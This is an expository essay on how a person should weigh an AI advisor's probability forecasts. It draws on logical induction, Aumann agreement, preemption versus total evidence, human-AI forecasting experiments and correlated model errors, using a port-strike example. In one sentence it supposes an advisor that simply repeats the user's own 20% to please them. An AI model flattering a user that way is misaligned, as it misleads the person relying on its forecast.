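Many mathematical questions don belong to any obvious class with a known success rate. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives a general theory of how to assign them probabilities. In its model, traders buy and sell tickets that each pay $1 if a particular mathematical statement is true, and the price of a ticket is the current probability of its statement. A slow but reliable process proves more statements every day. A *logical inductor* is a method of setting prices that no trader can exploit. A trader is any betting strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly,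 and it exploits the market if it makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

This condition has many consequences. For example, suppose the market kept pricing bets that a digit of π is 7 at 5%, for digits too distant to calculate yet. A trader could keep buying these bets and profit as the digits were calculated, so an inductor's prices must approach 10%, assuming no quick method predicts the digits better. The inductor therefore reaches sensible probabilities for the digits well before it can prove what they are.

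The inductor also trusts its later beliefs, which result from more computation. Let Pₙ be its probabilities on day n and let m be some later day. Then, roughly, for large n,

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > 0.95) ≥ 0.95

even if the inductor considers the statement φ unlikely on day n. This has the same threshold form as the trust principles that Dorst and his co-authors prefer to Reflection. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the inductor also doesn't expect its later beliefs to be wrong, on net, in any particular direction.

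An inductor's present belief cannot always match its later belief exactly. Let φ be the statement "On day m, the inductor will give φ a probability below 50%." If the inductor gives φ exactly 50% on day m, φ is false. So an inductor given advance information that its later probability will be exactly 50% gives φ a very low probability now. If the information is only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%, it gives φ about 50%. The theorem avoids this paradox by giving the present inductor slightly imprecise access to the later probability.

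Logical induction shows that an agent who isn't logically omniscient can have good reason to trust a better reasoner even when it can't follow that reasoner's reasoning. It doesn't show that the importer should believe 70%. The later inductor runs the same method as the earlier one and has all of its information, whereas the importer and the advisor are different reasoners with different histories. The guarantees also hold only in the long run and don't cover any particular day, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

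### Errors the principal cannot predict

*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on the AI safety website Arbital, offers a more usable standard. It calls an agent *epistemically efficient* relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if you could tell that it would overestimate the number by 10%, it could presumably follow the same reasoning and correct its estimate.

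Let Y be 1 if the port closes and 0 if it doesn't, let q be the advisor's forecast, and let K be what the importer knows. The advisor is efficient relative to the importer if, by the importer's own credences,

E(Y − q | K) = 0

The importer must adopt the advisor's number only if the condition still holds once K includes the forecast. Suppose the importer thinks the advisor is equally likely to say 30% or 10%, and that closures follow 40% of the higher forecasts and none of the lower ones. Before hearing the number, they expect the average forecast and the closure rate to both be 20%, so they cannot predict the direction of the error. After hearing 30%, they can predict that the forecast is too low, because they think the right figure is 40%.

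A single mistake, even an embarrassing one, doesn't refute a claim of efficiency. Stock prices are often wrong, and Arbital compares efficiency to the view that nobody can reliably say in advance in which direction. To refute the claim, the importer needs a rule, fixed beforehand and based on things they know, that picks out cases where the forecasts miss in one direction. They might suspect that the advisor's forecasts are too high when union leaders are up for re-election. If it gave a 60% chance of closure in each of 100 such disputes and only 45 ended in one, the 15-point gap would be about three times what chance usually produces. Fixing the rule beforehand matters because an importer who tried fifty irrelevant rules on samples of that size would expect two or three of them to show a gap of at least ten points by luck.

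A reader's comment on the Arbital page offers a short proof that a superintelligence would pass this test. The proof assumes that the superintelligence corrects every bias it knows about, and that it can predict its own errors at least as well as people can. It would then know about any bias that people can predict, and would already have corrected it. The first premise resembles what Alignment Research Center's *Research update* calls the "principle of unpredictable errors", a proposed requirement that a program estimating mathematical quantities from arguments should not be able to predict its own errors. The proof depends mostly on the second premise, which assumes much of what the proof is supposed to establish. Arbital itself notes that efficiency presupposes an agent that can always learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that people use.

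Another commenter objects that efficiency means being smarter in every way, while discussions of AI usually concern systems that are smarter in only some ways. An advisor can be far better than the importer on average and still have a blind spot that the importer knows about.

The market analogy is also imperfect. Traders who spot an error in a share price make money by correcting it. But as Arbital points out, many investors may see that a company has kept a bad chief executive for years and have no way to profit from fixing the mistake. An advisor's forecasts are more like the company's decisions in this respect. The advisor's errors shrink only if the developer keeps scoring its forecasts and retraining it, or if the advisor finds the errors itself.

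Relative efficiency does clarify what the importer needs to depart from 70%. The foreman's remark is enough if the advisor hasn't heard it. Once the advisor has heard it, the importer needs a reason to think the advisor misjudges such remarks in a known direction. "I still feel it's unlikely" isn't enough, and neither is a general argument the advisor must have heard many times, such as that most strike threats come to nothing.

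### Why Bayesians cannot agree to disagree

So far the importer has had to interpret a single statement from the advisor, but the two could instead talk back and forth. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two Bayesians start from the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

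If the importer's 20% and the advisor's 70% were common knowledge, the situations consistent with that knowledge could be divided into groups whose members the importer cannot tell apart. The importer's credence would have to be 20% in every group, or the 20% would not be common knowledge. The shared prior, restricted to these situations, would then give the event 20%. The same reasoning, with groups whose members the advisor cannot tell apart, shows that this prior would also give the event 70%, which is impossible.

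The theorem shows that a conversation must end in agreement, but not how to reach it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if the number of possible situations is finite, two such Bayesians reach agreement in finitely many rounds just by announcing their probabilities in turn. Suppose both parties know the outcomes of 70 past disputes and think the present one is equally likely to resemble any of them. The importer knows whether the port has written to ask its customers to collect their goods early, and the advisor knows whether the union's strike fund is full.

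| | Strike fund full | Strike fund empty | Importer's first credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letter | 5 of 10 closed | 0 of 15 closed | 20% |
| Letter | 9 of 10 closed | 0 of 35 closed | 20% |
| Advisor's first credence | 70% | 0% | |

The importer and the advisor tell each other only their forecasts. The importer has had no letter and says 20%. The advisor learns nothing from this, since the importer would have said the same with a letter. The advisor says 70%, from which the importer infers that the fund is full and moves to 50%. The advisor then infers that there was no letter and comes down to 50% as well. If there had been a letter, both would have ended at 90%.

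People can agree without pooling what they know. If two people each see a different one of two coin tosses, both give a 50% chance that the tosses match. They agree immediately and learn nothing from repeating the number, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw.

### How long agreement takes

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson asked whether two Bayesians with a common prior could reach agreement through conversation in a reasonable time. They can come within ε of each other with high probability by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Aaronson also gives a version for agents with limited computing power, whose conversation nobody could distinguish from that of perfect Bayesians. But as Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, this version still assumes that the agents can sample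 from the right probabilities, and the number of samples they need grows faster than exponentially as ε shrinks.

Collina and colleagues drop the assumptions of a common prior and perfect reasoning. Their example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two take turns predicting the outcome until their predictions are within ε of each other, then learn the actual outcome and move on to the next patient.

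In place of rationality, the protocol requires *conversation calibration*. Take all the cases in which one party said v′ and the other replied v in a given round. The replies are calibrated if the outcomes in those cases average v:

Σ (v − y) = 0

where y is each outcome and the sum runs over those cases. For example, 60% of the disputes in which the importer said 45% and the advisor then replied 60% must end in a closure. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition automatically, but it demands much less than Bayesian reasoning, because it looks only at the last two numbers and ignores the rest of the conversation.

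If both parties meet the condition, then over a long enough series of cases they agree within ε in all but a fraction δ of them, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This is because every substantial disagreement improves accuracy. If the advisor says 70%, the importer replies 50%, and half of such disputes end in a closure, then the mean squared error falls from 0.29 to 0.25. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point gap. While the parties differ by at least ε, each reply reduces the error by at least ε². The average error starts at no more than 1, so if a fraction δ of conversations lasted K rounds, K × δ × ε² could not exceed 1.

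With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, which is impractical for a doctor. This is a worst case, and the port conversation above took four messages. The parties can also exchange recommended actions instead of numbers, so the importer and the advisor would say only "reroute" or "don't". If they stop once each considers the other's choice nearly as good as their own, the limit falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds at the same settings, where ε now measures the loss from a slightly worse action.

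The final predictions are more accurate than either party's first ones, but may still be less accurate than the combined evidence allows. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) identifies conditions under which agreement pools the information. It also proves, without assumptions about the prior, that two Bayesians who agree are at least as accurate as the best linear formula using both parties' data. This guarantee doesn't help in the coin example, because the best linear formula there always predicts 50%. Agreement on actions has similar limits. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that reaching such agreement can take arbitrarily many bits even when a well-designed conversation would need few, and that the benefit of agreement can shrink exponentially as problems require more communication.

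### What a person and an AI system can manage

A person and an AI system can come close to common knowledge of their numbers by stating them in the same conversation. A common prior is much less realistic. The importer and the advisor could agree on a base rate for port closures, but Aumann's theorem requires them to agree on the probability of every possible situation, including what evidence each might have seen. In the 70-dispute example, an advisor using a different table would misread the importer's 50%. The theorem also assumes that both parties calculate perfectly, so it doesn't cover an analyst expert who has the same information as the principal but reasons better.

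Conversation calibration allows for an advisor that reasons better, because it concerns only how replies relate to outcomes, not whether better data or better reasoning produced them. Collina and colleagues give an efficient procedure that lets an AI meet this condition, at least approximately. It takes any existing model, uses its prediction as the opening message, and adjusts later replies based on past outcomes. This suits a hospital or a freight insurer, which sees many similar cases and soon learns how they turned out.

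The human side is harder, because no procedure can adjust a doctor's replies. In the urn experiments of Conlon and colleagues, people responded too little to what others had learned. If doctors do the same, their replies will stay too close to their first opinions and fail the test. A hospital could at least measure this from its own records and show its doctors the result.

An importer with a single dispute has no such record, and the guarantee covers only a long series of cases. Agreement also proves little by itself, because an advisor that wanted to please could repeat the importer's 20%. But the importer and the advisor can discuss more than numbers. For example, two people who had each seen one coin toss could find out whether the tosses matched by saying "heads" or "tails".

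## Should the forecast replace the principal's own judgement or be added to it?

Suppose the importer has told the advisor everything they know, including the foreman's remark, and the advisor still says 70%. The importer has read the advisor's reasons and still thinks 20% is about right. Philosophers disagree about what the importer should do with their own estimate. On the *preemption* view, the advisor's verdict replaces the importer's own reasons, which should no longer influence what they believe about the port. On the *total evidence* view, the verdict is one more reason, perhaps a very strong one, which the importer should weigh with the rest.

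Preemption began in political philosophy, where Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's orders replace the reasons of the people who obey them. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, describes how Linda Zagzebski applied the same framework to belief. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also counts Arnon Keren, and Constantin and Grundmann, among the view's defenders. Constantin and Grundmann treat replacement as a kind of defeat, in which learning that a better judge has considered a question gives someone a reason to distrust their own assessment of it. That person still has their evidence but should stop relying on it for that question.

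### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption has two premises. The first is that the authority is right more often than you are on some range of questions. The second is that if you do anything short of deferring completely, you will be less accurate than the authority. It follows that you should defer completely.

Suppose that in 100 past disputes the importer and the advisor each made a yes-or-no prediction about whether the port would close. The advisor was right 80 times and the importer 60 times, and they disagreed 40 times. Exactly one of them was right in each disagreement, so the advisor must have been right in 30 of the 40 and the importer in 10. An importer who always copied the advisor would have been right 80 times, compared with 70 on average for one who sided with the advisor in a random half of the disagreements.

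The second premise is the controversial one. Jennifer Lackey suggests deferring except when you are certain that the authority is wrong. This helps only if you are right more often than the authority in those cases. If the importer felt certain in eight of the 40 disagreements and was right in six of them, overriding the advisor in those eight would raise the total to 84. If they were right in only two, their usual rate in disagreements, the total would fall to 76.

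Defenders of preemption reply that someone who can reliably spot an advisor's mistakes is the better judge in those cases, so the advisor was never an authority on them. This reply defends the premise by making it nearly true by definition. The importer still has to work out whether the advisor has authority in the present dispute.

Keren defends preemption but rejects this argument for it. He points out that people could suspend judgement whenever they disagree with the authority. The importer would then have 10 false beliefs instead of 20, but would also give up 30 true ones. An importer who knows that the advisor is right in three out of four disagreements can instead be 75% confident in its answer, rather than either accepting it outright or suspending judgement.

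### The test for replacement

The second premise also has a deeper problem when forecasts are probabilities, because a worse forecast can then improve a better one. Suppose that in each of 100 disputes the advisor put the chance of a closure at 70% and the importer put it at 20%, and that 60 of the disputes ended in a closure. The advisor's Brier score is 0.25 and the importer's is 0.40, so the advisor was much more accurate on these disputes. But giving the importer's forecast a fifth of the weight produces a combined forecast of 60%, which scores 0.24. If 70 of the disputes had ended in a closure, any weight on the importer's forecast would have made the score worse.

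The general condition is easy to derive. Let p be the principal's probability, q the advisor's, Y the outcome (1 or 0), and w the weight that the principal keeps on their own view. The mixture is q + w(p − q), and its mean squared error is

mean of (q − Y)² + 2w × mean of (q − Y)(p − q) + w² × mean of (p − q)²

The first term is the advisor's own error, and the last term adds error that grows with the disagreement. Mixing can therefore help only if the middle term is negative. This happens when the advisor's forecasts tend to be too high when they are above the principal's and too low when they are below. The first premise of the track-record argument doesn't rule this out.

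The middle term is zero if, for any evidence E that the principal might have,

π(A | q, E) = π(A | q) = q

The first equality means that the forecast screens off the principal's evidence, in the sense used for Reflection. The second means that the principal can adopt the forecast without adjusting it. If only the first holds, the importer should ignore their own evidence but correct the advisor's number for its usual error. If both hold, the importer should replace 20% with 70%.

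The table shows two possible records for disputes in which the advisor said 70%. In both, the advisor is calibrated overall and has a better Brier score than the principal in every cell.

| | Closures where the importer had said 20% | Closures where the importer had said 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast screens off the importer's view | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| The forecast does not screen it off | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

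An importer with the second record should move to 60% in this dispute. They would be wrong to replace their own judgement entirely, even though the advisor is a better forecaster.

Something like the second row happens in practice. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report, describes an AI system that was less accurate than the prices in busy prediction markets but still improved accuracy when combined with them. A less accurate human can add to a better advisor's forecast in the same way. Preemption is therefore too strong a rule for advisors who are merely better, though it is correct for an advisor that has all of the principal's evidence and makes full use of it.

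### Absurd advice and small weights

Lackey's best-known objection to preemption is that experts sometimes say absurd things. In the standard example, a doctor with an excellent record tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's advice replaced all the patient's own reasons, the patient would seem to have no grounds for refusing.

A preemptionist can answer that the patient's knowledge about pills still bears on whether to trust the doctor. Suppose the patient is 99% sure that the doctor is reliable, and thinks there is a one in a million chance that anybody should take that many pills. An unreliable doctor would give such advice once in a thousand times, while a reliable one would give it only if it were right. After hearing the advice, the patient should be about 91% confident that the doctor is unreliable.

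This answer is sound, but it accepts part of the total evidence view, because the patient's own opinion of the advice has affected what they end up believing. The same is true whenever people are not certain that their advisor is superior. An importer who is 95% sure of the advisor's superiority after hearing the forecast, and would otherwise stay at 20%, should be at 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 20% = 67.5%. This is strictly a total evidence view, but the result is within three points of the 70% that preemption gives, and the importer reroutes the cargo in either case. The importer also can't dismiss the forecast as absurd, since a 70% chance of a closure during a pay dispute is plausible, unlike advice to take 4,000 pills an hour.

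Worsnip sets out a further argument for complete deference. People tend to be overconfident, so they will probably give their own assessment more than the small weight it deserves, and they may do better to give it none. The argument is strongest for people who lack competence on the question, such as someone without technical training who tries to work out from raw climate data whether humans are warming the planet. Worsnip also thinks that Lackey's objection is stronger against deferring to a single expert than against deferring to a near-consensus of experts.

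Other defenders of the total evidence view care about more than accuracy. Christoph Jäger emphasises understanding, which someone doesn't gain by only copying a number. Katherine Dormandy objects that preemption detaches people's beliefs from the reasons they already had. These are good grounds for reading the advisor's explanation, but they don't support a probability of 45% over one of 70%.

### Lange's four conditions

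Lange applies the debate to AI systems that are reliably better placed than their users in some domain. He rejects preemption for these systems because he thinks AI makes preemption's familiar problems worse. Users may see an impressive record and assume that the system has already considered everything they know. AI systems can also shape what their users read, and they don't show the hesitation that might reveal a human expert's doubts. Finally, when a system returns only a verdict, users who let it preempt their judgement give up their own reasons without getting new ones.

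The first worry applies directly to the importer, who might never mention the foreman's remark if they assumed the advisor already knew about it. The other worries apply less to today's forecasting systems. A forecast of 70% already conveys uncertainty, and the system Alexander consulted about colds gave four reasons and 212 sources.

Lange's alternative is to defer by default, but to withhold or revisit that deference under any of four conditions.

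| Condition | Example in the port dispute | Would a preemptionist object? |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the system's validated domain | Nobody has tested the advisor on strikes | No, since the advisor may not be an authority on strikes |
| Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | Its forecasts are too high when union leaders face re-election | No, for a similar reason |
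| A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees | A second system says 30% | No, since the importer cannot adopt both numbers |
| The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The foreman's remark, before the importer passes it on | Yes, if the advisor still counts as an authority |

Lange calls this a total evidence view, meaning that the AI's output does not replace the user's reasons. But his rule ends with "Otherwise, U defers to AEA", where U is the user and AEA the AI authority. So if the importer has shared the foreman's remark and none of the other conditions applies, they should believe 70% and disregard their original 20%. His rule is very close to preemption with a list of exceptions, most of which preemptionists already accept.

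Only the fourth condition restricts preemption much, and an importer who follows one of Lange's suggestions, asking the system for an updated assessment, goes back to deferring. The conditions also don't settle what the importer should believe once they stop deferring. New evidence such as the foreman's remark is a reason to adjust the 70% rather than return to 20%.

Lange also argues that users who watch for these conditions will keep their skills, whereas experts who always copy an AI may lose the ability to notice when it fails. That is a good reason for the importer to make their own estimate before asking for the advisor's, but it doesn't show that the estimate should affect their final credence this time.

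### Broken legs

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared statistical predictions with the judgement of clinicians, gave the classic example of a justified override. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't take into account. You would be right to put the chance well below 90%, however good the formula's record is.

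The broken leg is a plain fact that is not among the formula's inputs, and hardly anyone with a newly broken leg goes to the cinema. Few reasons for doubting a forecast are as clear. To bring the advisor's 70% below the 40% at which rerouting stops being worthwhile, the importer needs evidence that the advisor hasn't already counted and that is more than 3.5 times as likely if the port stays open as if it closes. The importer judges the foreman's remark to be only twice as likely if the port stays open, so it isn't enough.

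People vary widely in how readily they override AI systems. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied radiologists who used AI to look for pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both radiologist and AI found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days. This suggests that many of the overrides were mistakes, but it doesn't prove it, since treatment may have dissolved some real clots before the follow-up.

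Forecasters in general also seem to find it difficult to adjust a good forecast. The ForecastBench benchmark includes questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in a forum post, *The Copier Line*, that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had scored worse than they would have by copying the price. None had beaten the price once he allowed for the number of forecasters tested, although the median of a group of superforecasters came close. Some forecasters may have had information that the price lacked, as in the second row of the earlier table, but given it too much weight or applied it in the wrong places.

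### Guessing ages with an AI assistant

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* is the largest experiment discussed here on how people revise probabilities after AI advice. Its 377 participants, all living in the United States, each looked at 160 photographs of faces and used a slider to state the probability that the person was over 21. They then received one of two messages from an "AI Assistant", "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answers. A bonus payment rewarded accurate probabilities both before and after the advice. Excluding a few rounds in which participants ran out of time, the data contain 60,252 pairs of probabilities from before and after the advice.

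If we count a probability above 50% as a prediction of "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% afterwards. The AI alone was right 76.3% of the time, more often than 91% of participants were in their final answers. Participants left their belief unchanged in 78.6% of cases, often because the AI had agreed with them. Their first judgement matched the AI's on 62.5% of the photographs, which implies that the AI was right in roughly 70% of the disagreements. The 32 participants who never changed their belief were no better at judging ages than the others.

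The experiment found three patterns:

- People who were nearly certain and heard the AI agree hardly moved. Those at 90% or above changed by less than one point on average after "Over 21".
- People who were nearly certain and heard the AI disagree moved a lot. Those at 10% or below went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after "Over 21".
- People with moderate views moved less. Those just below 50% rose by about eight points after "Over 21".

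Bayes' theorem suggests nearly the opposite. The AI's answer was "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. If its errors are independent of the participant's, someone who starts at 2.5% should move only to about 7%, while someone who starts at 45% should move to about 69%. Participants who started near 2.5% moved too far, and those near 45% moved much too little. The large movements may be partly sensible, since people who say 2.5% are often overconfident and may realise this when the AI's answer contradicts theirs. But the unsure participants, who had the most to gain from the advice, made little use of it.

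This is why the quasi-Bayesian model, which lets people give too much or too little weight to their prior and to the advice, captured only 42% of the predictable variation in how people updated. The contraction rule and weighted inertial updating each captured about 91%, because both predict that people move more when their opinions are further from the advice. But the best-fitting model varied by participant. It was the quasi-Bayesian model for 38% of them, the contraction rule for 34% and inertial updating for 28%.

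Half of the participants were told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, that it did better than most humans, and how often it was right about people over and under 21. They updated in much the same way as the participants who were told none of this. An importer who has read the advisor's accuracy statistics may therefore still not know how to use them.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

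Participants judging faces had no information that the AI lacked, but professionals often have some. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to give probabilities for various diseases from chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test.

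The AI, an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their probabilities towards the AI's predictions. They became more accurate when its predictions were confident and less accurate when its predictions were uncertain.

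Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, which the researchers call *automation neglect*. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. The researchers show that automation neglect alone could not make AI advice harmful, but treating the predictions as independent can.

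Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray raises both the radiologist's probability and the AI's to 30%. If neither has any other evidence, the right answer is still 30%. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent evidence arrives at 62%. One who also gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, measured in log-odds, arrives at 46%. The two errors partly cancel, but the radiologist still does worse than without the AI. If treatment is worthwhile above 40%, the patient receives it unnecessarily.

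These results count against both philosophical views as practical advice. The clinical histories contained useful information that the AI lacked, so its prediction did not screen off what the radiologists knew. But the radiologists combined the two sources so badly that adding the prediction to their own evidence did not help them on average. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these errors, cases should usually go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction.

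### When people and AI do better together

AI advice has improved human forecasts, at least compared with weaker help. In the randomised trial *AI-augmented predictions*, some people made forecasts with a language model assistant built to forecast well, some with a deliberately noisy one, and a control group with a less powerful model that gave no specific forecasting advice. When one question with an unusually large effect on the results is excluded, the good assistant made people's forecasts 41% more accurate than the control group's, and even the noisy one made them 29% more accurate.

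The assistants ran on GPT-4-Turbo, a model that is now several generations old, so the size of the effect may differ today. The comparison also doesn't show whether people should have added their own judgement at all. That would require comparing people who have an assistant with the assistant working alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on people working with generative AI, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. It falls to 0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded, and the results vary widely between tasks.

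The same researchers had found a similar gap in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the gap depended on who was better alone. The combination beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations where the human was better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. The importer, who has consulted a better forecaster, is in the second situation. Few of these experiments involved forecasts of real events, but they give the importer little reason to expect that adjusting the 70% by feel will improve it.

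People working with an AI are sometimes more accurate than either would be alone. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with AI systems that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than an incorrect one. Each ten-point rise in that chance improved joint accuracy by about two percentage points, relative to the better of the person and the AI. People can apparently improve on the AI's answers when its confidence helps them tell which ones to doubt.

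Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that this is only a correlation. In the port dispute, the importer could supply local facts, such as what the foreman said, and let the advisor work out how much those facts should change the probability.

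## How much does a second model's agreement add?

The importer might ask a second AI system the same question, as Alexander did about colds, and get 70% again. The second answer deserves as much weight as the first if the system used different evidence, but it adds almost nothing if both systems used the same reports and interpreted them alike. Most real cases fall between these two.

### The effective number of advisors

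The calculation is simplest for a quantity, such as the length of a closure in days. Suppose n advisors each estimate it, with errors that average zero and have the same variance, σ² (the mean squared error). Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two advisors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², divided by n²:

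variance of the average = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

The average of m independent advisors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

This m is the *effective number of advisors*. As n grows, m approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, ten advisors are worth 1.8 independent ones, and any larger panel is still worth less than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for normally distributed errors and called them "remarkably low". Panels of AI models that grade other models' answers are limited in the same way. Ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), and nine were worth 2.2 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

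The limit exists because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between advisors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this by asking 15 fairly small models for rough estimates of hard-to-know quantities, hundreds of times per question. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and a random remainder. For the median model, the average error accounted for 91% of the variance, so thirty answers from the same model were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Combining the thirty reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, which suggests that an importer would gain little accuracy by asking the same system repeatedly.

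### Three models that all say 70%

The same formula works for probabilities if the forecasts are in log-odds, where 70% is 0.85 and 30% is −0.85. Suppose everyone started at even odds, and each model's reports follow a bell curve centred on μ when a closure is coming and on −μ when it isn't, with a variance of 2μ in both cases. That variance makes each model calibrated, because applying Bayes' theorem to a single report then gives back the reported probability. Let r be the correlation between two models' reports among disputes with the same outcome.

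The average of n reports has the same two centres, but its variance is 2μ[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. The ratio of the heights of the two curves at the observed average gives the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the new log-odds:

combined log-odds = average log-odds × n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

The importer therefore multiplies the average log-odds by the effective number of advisors. The table does this for models that all say 70%.

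| Correlation given the outcome | 2 models | 3 models | 10 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 93% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 86% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 73% | 74% | 74% |

The importer would be justified in assigning a probability of 93% if three independent models agreed, but only 73% if the models had a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, no number of agreeing models would justify more than about 74%.

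If the shared starting point was not 50%, the person using the forecasts instead multiplies their distance from that starting point, measured in log-odds. For example, if everyone started at 20%, three reports of 70% would justify a forecast of over 99% if they were independent, and 77% if they had a correlation of 0.8.

Although dependence between two models makes their agreement less informative, it can make their disagreement more informative. Suppose everyone started at even odds and the second model's forecast is 50%. If the second model is independent of the first, its forecast adds no evidence either way, and the importer should stay at 70%. If their correlation is 0.8, the importer should drop to 62%, because a model so similar to the first would probably have given a forecast near 70% if the evidence were good.

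The model assumes that all advisors are equally good and that their errors are equally correlated on every question. But real advisors may err separately on ordinary questions and together on strange ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on the same 5% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

### Why the correlation of errors misleads

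The table shows the correlation that remains once the outcome is fixed. Two good forecasters often agree because both correctly expect a closure, and that kind of agreement doesn't reduce the value of consulting both. For yes-or-no events, subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast and correlating the resulting errors across many questions gives badly misleading answers.

Suppose half of all events happen. Two forecasters each say either 60% or 40%, are on the right side of 50% in 60% of cases, and are independent given the outcome. If an event happens, each forecaster's error (forecast minus outcome) is −0.4 or −0.6, with an average of −0.48. If it doesn't, the error is 0.4 or 0.6, with an average of 0.48. The outcome therefore changes each forecaster's average error by 0.96, while the forecasts vary by only 0.2. Each error has a variance of 0.24, of which 0.48², or 0.2304, comes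 from the outcome that the forecasters share. The correlation between their errors is 0.2304/0.24 = 0.96.

When both forecasters say 60%, events happen 69% of the time, so the second forecaster adds exactly as much to the log-odds as the first. Someone who put 0.96 into the formula would wrongly conclude that the two are worth only 1.02 independent forecasters.

Suppose two calibrated forecasters have the same Brier score and are independent given the outcome. The correlation of their errors then equals their Brier score divided by the score they would get by always stating the base rate. It is 0.96 for the pair above, but only 0.36 for a pair who say 90% or 10% and are right 90% of the time. The measure therefore makes poor forecasters look much more dependent on each other than good ones, even though both pairs are independent given the outcome.

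At the other extreme, two forecasters who both state the true chance of every event have identical errors, so their errors have a correlation of 1. The second forecast adds nothing here, but only because the first was already as good as possible. The correlation is not a sign of a shared blind spot, since neither forecaster made a mistake.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) calculated errors in this way for older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and he concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". But their Brier scores were between 0.16 and 0.18. If half the events happened, the errors of calibrated forecasters with those scores would have a correlation of about 0.70 even if their forecasts were independent given the outcome.

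Spiro also repeated the analysis without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. The Brier scores rose to between 0.21 and 0.25. For those scores, the same calculation gives about 0.93, well above the 0.78 he found. These comparisons are rough because the models were not well calibrated. The models may well share many errors, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't show that they do.

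### What to measure instead

The most direct test is to collect past questions to which both models assigned a probability of about 70% and count how many of the events happened. If 70% did, the second model's agreement adds nothing. If 84% did, and the base rate was 50%, the models are effectively independent.

Few records contain enough such cases. A shorter record may still be enough to estimate the correlation of the two models' log-odds, separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Unless each question's starting log-odds are subtracted first, two models that use only the base rates will seem dependent, because both give high numbers for common events and low numbers for rare ones.

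Another method is to find the weighted average of two forecasts that would have had the best Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* used this method to combine an AI system's forecasts with market prices. On 1,610 questions from busy markets, the system got a third of the weight, and including it improved the score from 0.111 for the price alone to 0.106. On an easier set, the price got only 14% of the weight, and including it made the system's score slightly worse on questions that weren't used to fit the weights.

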